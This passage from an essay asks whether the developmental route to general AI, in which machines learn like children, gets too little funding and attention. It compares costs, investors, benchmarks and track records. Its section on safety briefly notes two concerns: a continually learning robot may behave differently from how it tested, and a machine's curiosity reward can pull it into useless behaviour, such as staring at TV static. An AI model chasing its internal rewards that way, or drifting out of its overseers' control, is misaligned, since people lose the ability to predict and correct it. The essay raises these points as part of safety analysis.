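| Whole-brain emulation | Fewer than 500 people | It leaves out most of neuroscience |
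| Evolutionary search | A few hundred papers a year at GECCO, its main conference | Most are about engineering problems such as timetables |
| Augmentation | $650 million raised by Neuralink in 2025 | The company's first products are for people with paralysis |

Emulation has received far more public money than the developmental route. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, cost about €600 million over ten years, roughly 70 times the iCub grant. Most of that money went to neuroscience and computing rather than to copying anyone's brain, but emulation can use the results. Evolutionary search benefits from the scaling route, since AlphaEvolve and its imitators run on large language models. Augmentation has investors because a better implant or IVF test can be sold long before the technology greatly raises anyone's intelligence. The developmental route is unusual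 mainly in lacking a large sponsor with another reason to fund it, although household robots may eventually attract one.

### How the mix has changed since 2009

The developmental approach used to be much closer to the centre of AGI research, which was then a small field. In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap, later published as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They had a rough idea of the goal but couldn't agree on a starting point, because each approach assumed a different initial state. They decided to follow the order of human development, from birth to adulthood.

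One axis of their map follows Piaget's stages. The other comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasized what children learn from other people. He thought a parent or teacher helps most by getting a child to do things slightly beyond what the child could do alone. Adams and colleagues placed seven test scenarios on the map as milestones. They also adopted an existing list of requirements for AGI, but changed one to let a system alter its own structure dramatically as it grew, provided no programmer stepped in.

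This is limited evidence, because the roadmap used child development to order the milestones and deliberately left open how a machine should get from one to the next. A machine with the abilities of a six-year-old programmed by hand could still have passed the six-year-old's test. Even so, it seems very unlikely that a large laboratory would organize its plans around Piaget's theory of child development today.

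Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 45 AGI projects in 2017. They included Flowers, the French group led by Oudeyer, and GoodAI, a Czech company that wanted to teach its system skills gradually, as a school does. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, which was trying to model the brain. An update in 2020 found 72 active projects, partly because it included some that the first survey had missed.

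Neither survey sorted projects by route, and counting projects hides most of what changed, because a professor with two students and OpenAI each count as one project. The variety of approaches on the 2017 list may well have survived, but a few of the projects on it now have larger budgets than all the others combined.

### What researchers said they believed

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Some 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so the imbalance does not reflect a consensus that scaling will work.

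Respondents who doubted one route didn't necessarily favour another, although the result is often quoted as support for alternatives. Some of the 76% probably wanted to add symbolic logic to neural networks, some probably wanted better memory, and some may have thought AGI impossible or not worth pursuing. The survey gives no reason to think many of them wanted to raise a child machine.

The survey is also out of date. Since it came out, Astra has learned unfamiliar games with fewer moves than most people need, and METR has found models that finish some week-long tasks. Some respondents would presumably be more optimistic now. Others could fairly answer that developers did more than scale up, since reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of training. "Current approaches" meant something different in 2025, so both sides can cite the progress since then as evidence.

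### Developmental ideas under other names

The best argument against neglect is that machine-learning researchers have taken up many developmental ideas and simply don't call them that.

Machine-learning researchers have adopted some developmental ideas, most clearly curiosity. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for improving its predictions. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI used a curiosity reward to train a program that beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which ordinary rewards are so rare that earlier programs scored almost nothing. Curriculum learning has a similar history. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that a small network learned grammar better if it began with simple sentences or a short memory. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues cited his work when they introduced curriculum learning to a wider machine-learning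 audience in 2009.

World models, which let a program predict the effects of its actions, are now a large research topic. DeepMind's Dreamer learns such a model and practises inside it. A version published in *Nature* in 2025 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, without seeing any human play.

A study that won one of the best-paper awards at NeurIPS in 2025 bears even more directly on the developmental route. Kevin Wang and colleagues had simulated robots explore on their own, without rewards or demonstrations, and learn to reach whatever goal they were given. Most networks in this kind of work have two to five layers. Wang's team used as many as 1,024, and performance rose between 2 and 50 times, depending on the task. The deeper networks also learned new ways of moving. This is some of the best evidence so far that a learner with a bigger network can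 learn more from its own experience. But each robot learned only to move itself or to handle objects, and nobody taught it anything.

A count of ICDL papers misses all this work. Paper Copilot found 174 NeurIPS papers with the keyword "Reinforcement Learning". If only one in ten of them were about learners that choose what to explore, that would be about 17 papers, nearly three times the number of ICDL titles that mention curiosity or similar terms.

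Well-known researchers are also arguing for the whole approach, so it isn't short of attention. The paper that proposed Systems A, B and M had authors at Meta, New York University, Berkeley and a leading French graduate school, and newspapers covered it (for example, The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026)).

But researchers can use these parts without pursuing the developmental route. Someone who adds a curiosity reward to a game-playing program usually wants a higher score in that game. Dreamer has no teacher and starts again for each new game. Work that combines the parts in one learner and keeps it running long enough for earlier skills to help with later ones remains rare. The route as a whole is therefore probably neglected, even though researchers study its parts.

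### Companies that want machines to learn from experience

Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into companies whose founders think today's models learn the wrong way. Three of these companies are much larger than anything developmental robotics has had before, though only one clearly has a developmental plan.

Ineffable Intelligence comes closest to the developmental route. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton, founded the company in London. It raised about $1 billion in 2026. Silver wants to build a system that discovers knowledge by acting and learning from the results, without starting from human data. Like AlphaZero, such a system would learn nothing if it never acted. It would have four of the five developmental features. It would lack the fifth, social teaching, but might become very capable without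 it.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, also raised about $1 billion in 2026. It builds world models that learn from video and other sensor data and that machines can use to plan. Learning from recordings isn't developmental, though LeCun often compares this approach with how babies learn about the physical world. AMI is mainly building what his paper with Dupoux and Malik calls System A. Its approach could become developmental if the company let its machines choose their own experience and keep learning from it, and LeCun has described how that might work.

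Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024 with two colleagues, and it had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the system he had in mind to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first but is eager to go out and learn any job. That sounds much like Turing's plan. However, the company has published almost nothing about its methods, and a 15-year-old has already been through the part of childhood that developmental researchers find hardest to reproduce. If Sutskever plans to substitute pretraining on human text for that part, the company is taking the scaling route and adding continual learning.

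Private investors have now put about a hundred times as much into the route through Ineffable alone as the European Union put into iCub, so learning from experience can attract funding. But Ineffable's $1 billion is only 0.2% of the data-centre plan, and the companies taking this route have so far mostly announced aims. A company that raised money to avoid human data could also start using it if its rivals' models keep improving.

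### Does it deserve more?

Suppose that each doubling of a route's budget adds the same amount of progress. The value of one extra dollar then works out as

value of an extra dollar = promise of the route / money it already gets

If scaling is ten times as promising as the developmental route but gets a thousand times as much money, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good on the developmental route. Arguments that a field is neglected usually rely on a calculation like this, because the first few researchers in a field tend to find the easiest results.

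The rule is wrong if a route needs a large sum before it produces anything. Dupoux and colleagues think the search for a good starting state may take millions of simulated lives. If so, ten million dollars might pay for some interesting robots without helping to answer the main question. A lack of money may also not be the main problem. Adams and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle to AGI research was the lack of a common framework for comparing results, and Guerin had made much the same complaint about developmental learning a year earlier. Doubling the number of laboratories would make results even harder to compare if each built its own robot in its own world.

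A better test of the route's promise would be to scale up one developmental learner in several steps, with a larger network, more objects and a teacher who introduces harder material, and see whether it learns later skills faster than earlier ones. The Okinawa robots are small enough that the first few steps would cost very little by a large laboratory's standards. If learning sped up from one step to the next, there would be a strong case for spending much more. If it levelled off, as Coral's network did when given extra replay, the small amount of current work might be about right.

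## Why fewer researchers take the developmental route

Nobody has run that test. Supporters of the developmental route usually blame circumstances, such as the cost of computing or the lack of anything to sell along the way. Sceptics reply that researchers tried the route, got poor results and sensibly moved on. Both explanations fit the small size of the field, so choosing between them depends on what else each one predicts.

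### The price of a million childhoods

An engineer training an ordinary network can adjust it after every batch of examples. Someone searching for a good starting state for a child machine waits far longer for feedback because, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, a whole life gives the search just one data point. They therefore expect the search to need millions of simulated lives.

They don't put a price on this, but a rough one is easy to work out. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. Three years last about 10^8 seconds, so one early childhood takes

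10^15 FLOPS × 10^8 seconds = 10^23 FLOP

and a million take 10^29 FLOP.

| Computing power of the learner | One three-year childhood | A million childhoods | Multiple of the largest published training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOPS | 10^21 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 2 |
| 10^15 FLOPS | 10^23 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP | 200 |
| 10^17 FLOPS | 10^25 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP | 20,000 |

These totals cover only running the brain. They leave out the simulated home the child would grow up in and the computation needed for learning. In today's networks, working out how to change the connections takes about twice as much computation as running the network.

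Under other assumptions, the search could take much less compute. The learner could be far smaller than a brain, at least while researchers are comparing designs. A language model could propose sensible changes to the starting state, as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so that fewer learners are run on bad designs. Researchers could also drop poor candidates early. Suppose they start a million learners, keep the best 10,000 after 1% of a childhood, and keep the best 100 after 10%. That takes about 11,000 childhoods, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is twice the compute of the largest published training run. But early ability may predict later ability poorly. One per cent of a three-year childhood is eleven days, and at that age a zebra can run while a human baby can't hold up its head.

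Cost probably explains why nobody has carried out the full search, but it doesn't explain well why hardly anyone has raised even one large learner for a long time. A single childhood would take about one five-thousandth of the compute used in the largest published training run. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that a chip performing 10^14 FLOPS cost about $10,000. Ten would provide enough FLOPS for one learner, though he warns that memory and the speed of moving data could matter more. A first attempt with a hand-made starting state would probably go badly, as Turing also expected.

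### Text as a shortcut

A network that predicts text can learn from human writing what a child learns by touching a hot stove. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to do without human data. Yet he calls that data a "fossil fuel" that provided an "amazing shortcut", and compares learning from experience to renewable energy, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. By that comparison, researchers had good reason to use human text first.

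Free data is apparently not the only reason researchers prefer copying people to developmental methods. The web contains very little about physical skills such as how hard to grip an egg, yet most robotics groups pay for recordings of people operating robots by remote control instead of letting the robots explore. Dupoux and colleagues think that remote control limits how many skills a robot can gain and how fast and agile it can be, so copying people may lose its advantage.

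Copied knowledge also has the drawback that a system may be unable to verify it. Guerin quotes a principle of Sutton's, that what an AI can learn and keep up to date is limited to what it is able to check for itself. A robot that has only read that cups break has no experience to draw on when it encounters a steel cup. Reinforcement learning has eased this problem mainly in mathematics and programming, where a model can quickly test its answers.

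### Nothing to sell at age two

*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023), written by two supporters of the route at the research centre PARC, describes two barriers that the route still has to cross. The Toddler Barrier comes at about age two, before speech is fluent. Crossing the Reading Barrier requires the ability to learn from written sources while judging which to trust. The paper's examples of future products include a kitchen robot that turns down the heat under a pan about to boil over and a research assistant that notices flaws in a planned experiment. A machine would need to be well past the Toddler Barrier to do either job.

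A company on the developmental route could therefore spend years building a system that nobody would buy. On the scaling route, companies could already sell a model that wrote mediocre advertising copy, and the revenue helped pay for a better one.

If the lack of a product keeps companies away from the developmental route, sponsors who don't need early sales should behave differently, and to some extent they have. Google paid for DeepMind's work on Go, which had no obvious market. Silver raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable at a valuation of $5.1 billion within months of leaving DeepMind, so investors will wait for a product if they trust the founder. But neither Google nor Silver's investors chose to fund a machine that grows up among people. The lack of a product explains why companies avoided the route in its early years better than it explains why patient, wealthy sponsors still prefer games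 and simulations.

### Tests that ignore how a skill was learned

Most benchmarks measure what a system can do when it is tested. A program that learned to stack blocks from its own experience gets the same score as one whose engineers wrote the stacking routine, and it gets a lower score if it sometimes drops a block.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how success on benchmarks can reinforce itself. A method that does well on popular benchmarks becomes fashionable, so more researchers tune it and find better settings, and its scores rise further. A rival method may fall behind only because fewer people have worked on it.

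Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, propose measuring growth instead. They find the hardest level at which a system still succeeds at least 70% of the time, then test it again later:

growth rate = (later level − earlier level) / time between tests

Suppose one program reaches level 8 in January and stays there for a year, while another climbs from level 2 to level 6. An ordinary leaderboard would rank the first program higher both times, although only the second is developing. The proposal to measure improvement as well comes from a small studio that tried it in one invented world of crafting puzzles. A learner that climbs four levels in a year may also stop at level 6. But someone choosing which child machine to keep raising would want to know each one's level and how much it has improved.

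If bad tests were holding the developmental route back, developmental learners should do better when the tests change. ARC-AGI-3 and BabyLM both reward efficient learning, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to what Dupoux and colleagues recommend for testing a whole learner. But a model from the scaling route did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, and fairly conventional networks won BabyLM. These results weaken the explanation but don't refute it, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count what a model learned before the game began, and neither test measures whether learning one skill makes the next one easier.

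### Chips that work best on batches

Sara Hooker, then at Google, described a similar kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but the approach did not gain wide acceptance until the 2010s. The processors of the time were bad at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that these networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at them. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

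A single developmental learner doesn't suit those chips nearly as well. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but fetch only 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory, and each weight takes up two bytes. If the learner has one stream of experience, the chip uses each weight only once per fetch, for one multiplication and one addition. It therefore manages 3 × 10^12 operations a second, or 0.3% of its capacity. An engineer training a language model avoids this by processing hundreds of pieces of text together, so that the chip uses each weight hundreds of times per fetch.

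Giving one learner many bodies and letting it learn from all of them at once would help. Engineers usually train game-playing programs this way, but the learner's experience would no longer be much like a childhood. Running a thousand different childhoods on the chip wouldn't help, because the learners would soon have different weights.

New chips could make the problem worse. Hooker put the cost of developing one at $30–80 million, and manufacturers spend that money on chips for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could lock the field into using transformers.

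Still, an approach can lose to others even when it has suitable tools. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write down knowledge as logical rules. They had programming languages made for this, and Japan's government backed a large project to build computers for it, but neural networks still beat their approach. Ineffable has also been able to start with ordinary hardware. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it uses Nvidia's standard AI chips. Hardware therefore seems to discourage research on one learner with one long life much more than research on learning from experience in general.

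### Somewhere to grow up

A search over childhoods needs a simulated world because real childhoods take too long. Suppose the search consists of 1,000 rounds, each with 1,000 learners growing up at the same time. If each childhood lasts three years, the search would take 3,000 years at natural speed. To finish in three years, the whole simulation, including the parents, would have to run 1,000 times faster than real life.

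According to Dupoux and colleagues, such a world would also need realistic sights, sounds and objects to handle, and it should keep changing so that the learner has a reason to adapt. It would also need simulated teachers who respond to the learner, and these are especially hard to provide in large numbers.

Language models may now make that last part easier, since they can talk at any hour and faster than people. A child machine with a language model as its parent would receive a lot of human text secondhand. This departs less from Turing's plan than it seems to, because human parents also pass on what they have read.

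Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known advocates of learning from experience, disagree about simulation. Silver's company trains its agents in simulated worlds. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed think the world is too complex for any simulator to capture and call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital. If they are right, better simulators won't solve the problem. Their own agents would have to learn in the real world at the speed of real events, which makes searching over whole lifetimes impractical.

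### Between three fields

A student who builds a robot that learns like an infant may struggle to find a department that wants it, because at an early stage the robot often meets none of the standards it will be judged by. Psychologists will ask whether it explains anything about children, roboticists whether it does anything useful, and machine-learning researchers whether it beats the best existing method.

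The fields also use different words for similar processes. Dupoux and colleagues note that psychologists call the way infants pick up grammar from what they hear "statistical learning", while engineers call the equivalent process in a machine "language modelling". Even within AI, researchers who study learning by observation have had little contact with those who study learning by action. Stefik and Price conclude that the developmental route needs what a former head of PARC called radical research, in which people from several disciplines follow one hard problem to its root.

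There have been serious joint efforts. MIT has a research programme that aims to reproduce the learning methods babies use up to 18 months, and eventually to build them into robots. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* describes a meeting of brain scientists and computer scientists at which Josh Tenenbaum, one of the programme's leaders, said AI's "oldest dream" was a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child. The paper by Dupoux and colleagues grew partly out of a 2025 workshop at Meta, whose participants included Alison Gopnik and other psychologists. The institutional explanation would be stronger if such efforts had got much further than single laboratories, but there is little sign of that yet.

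### Safety and the learner's own welfare

A developer can test a language model for weeks and then release it with the same weights. A household robot that keeps learning may behave differently on Friday from how it did in Monday's tests. Dupoux and colleagues see this as a trade-off between adaptability and control. They suggest that people should be able to audit and restrict System M, the part that decides what the machine learns and when.

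They also worry about the machine's internal rewards. Evolution favoured animals that had more offspring, but animals themselves seek food, play or novelty, and this sometimes leads to addiction or self-harm. A machine rewarded for curiosity could go wrong in a similar way, like the robot that watches television static for ever. Owners might miss the warning signs, because people tend to trust and grow attached to something that learns the way a child does.

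The machine's welfare is a separate problem. A robot that has to protect its body may need signals that work like pain or fear, and Dupoux and colleagues say this raises unresolved questions about its moral status. The search for a starting state would make these questions more pressing. A million three-year childhoods would total three million years of experience, most of it in rejected designs. Before starting, researchers would have to weigh even a small chance that such learners can suffer.

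Safety concerns explain little about why few researchers have taken the developmental route so far. If these concerns had kept researchers away, some of them would have said so, and the work would have stopped when the machines became capable enough to be dangerous. Instead, it stopped when robots could recognize a few toys. Safety concerns could matter much more if the route starts to succeed.

### The case that the field judged correctly

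Perhaps fewer researchers take this route because it has worked badly. The best evidence of this comes from people who wanted it to succeed. In 2005 Prince and colleagues listed six signs that a machine keeps developing, but they couldn't find full evidence of one of the most important, that the machine uses new skills to learn more. Guerin, who discusses their review, reached a similar conclusion in 2011. In 2023 Stefik and Price wrote that no project had fully reached the abilities of a two-year-old. In 2026 Dupoux and colleagues thought success was probably decades away.

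Computers improved enormously over those two decades, and developmental researchers could buy the same chips as everyone else. Yet reviewers kept finding that developmental learners did not build new skills on earlier ones, which suggests that a lack of computing power was not the only problem.

Another plausible reason is that neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones. Developers on the scaling route mostly avoid this by mixing all the data together, but a child machine has to learn things one after another for years. According to Erden, many of the known remedies work only if the tasks have clear boundaries or something tells the network which task it is doing, and everyday life provides neither. On this account, the developmental route depends on an ability that neural networks don't yet have.

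Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and says that he and Javed have the ideas to cure it. If he is right, researchers may have given up on the developmental route just before someone solved the problem.

Supporters can also point to the history of neural networks. A sceptic in the 1990s could have wrongly concluded that the field was right to neglect them, because decades of research had brought little success. But Hooker chose an example in which the neglected idea eventually succeeded, and many other ideas stayed neglected because they didn't work. Neural networks also had small, useful successes early on, such as reading handwritten digits, whereas developmental robots have produced very little that anyone would use.

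A better reply is that researchers have tried the route only on a small scale. Even the iCubs usually started each experiment from scratch. An approach that relies on years of accumulated learning can't achieve much in projects that last a few months. The poor record is good evidence that the route doesn't give quick results at low cost, but much weaker evidence about what a long, large project would achieve. For someone deciding where to work in 2015, the lack of quick, low-cost results was probably enough reason to choose another route.

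### Telling bad incentives from poor promise

Few researchers would take the developmental route if the incentives were bad or if the approach were unpromising, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the size of the field. We can distinguish them by looking at what happens when someone removes an obstacle.

| Observation | Expected if incentives were the problem | Expected if the route has poor promise | Evidence by late 2026 |
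|---|---|---|---|
| One developmental learner gets a bigger network, a richer world and more time | It learns later skills faster than earlier ones | Its progress levels off | Nobody has tried it at scale |
| Tests measure how efficiently a system learns | Developmental learners overtake others | Scaled-up models still win | Favours poor promise, though the tests are imperfect |
| Investors fund a company without asking for early sales | It keeps to learning from experience | It starts to rely on human data | Too early to tell |
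| Computers get much cheaper | Small laboratories make steady progress | The same gap remains | Favours poor promise |

The two explanations can both be true. A route may be promising in the long run and still be a bad choice while an easier one is producing results. The scaling route has now produced language models that could play the parent, write the simulators and propose starting states. If those tools make the developmental route practical, waiting will have been sensible, even if it was unplanned.

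Several prominent researchers have left the scaling route. Besides Silver and Sutskever, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* names Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and left to start Core Automation. He and Silver both see continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. These researchers know the scaling route well and could have stayed on it, so their choices are better evidence than a complaint from a rival laboratory. But the choices are evidence only of what they expect, since none of their companies has yet shown the results they hope for.

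After well-known researchers argued that models should learn from experience, investors provided billions of dollars within about two years. That speed counts against the idea that people in the field were unwilling to consider new approaches. But the money has gone mainly to the parts of the developmental approach that avoid the obstacles above. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Such programs can practise in many simulated worlds at once, run well on standard chips and get a clear score. No one has offered a billion dollars to develop robots that learn slowly from people, which have none of these advantages.

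Ineffable could still provide a useful test, because its founder has promised to do without human data, which made the scaling route so successful. If its agents keep gaining new kinds of ability this way, it will be much harder to argue that learning from experience was a poor choice. Sceptics will have a stronger case than they do now if the company starts training on human text.
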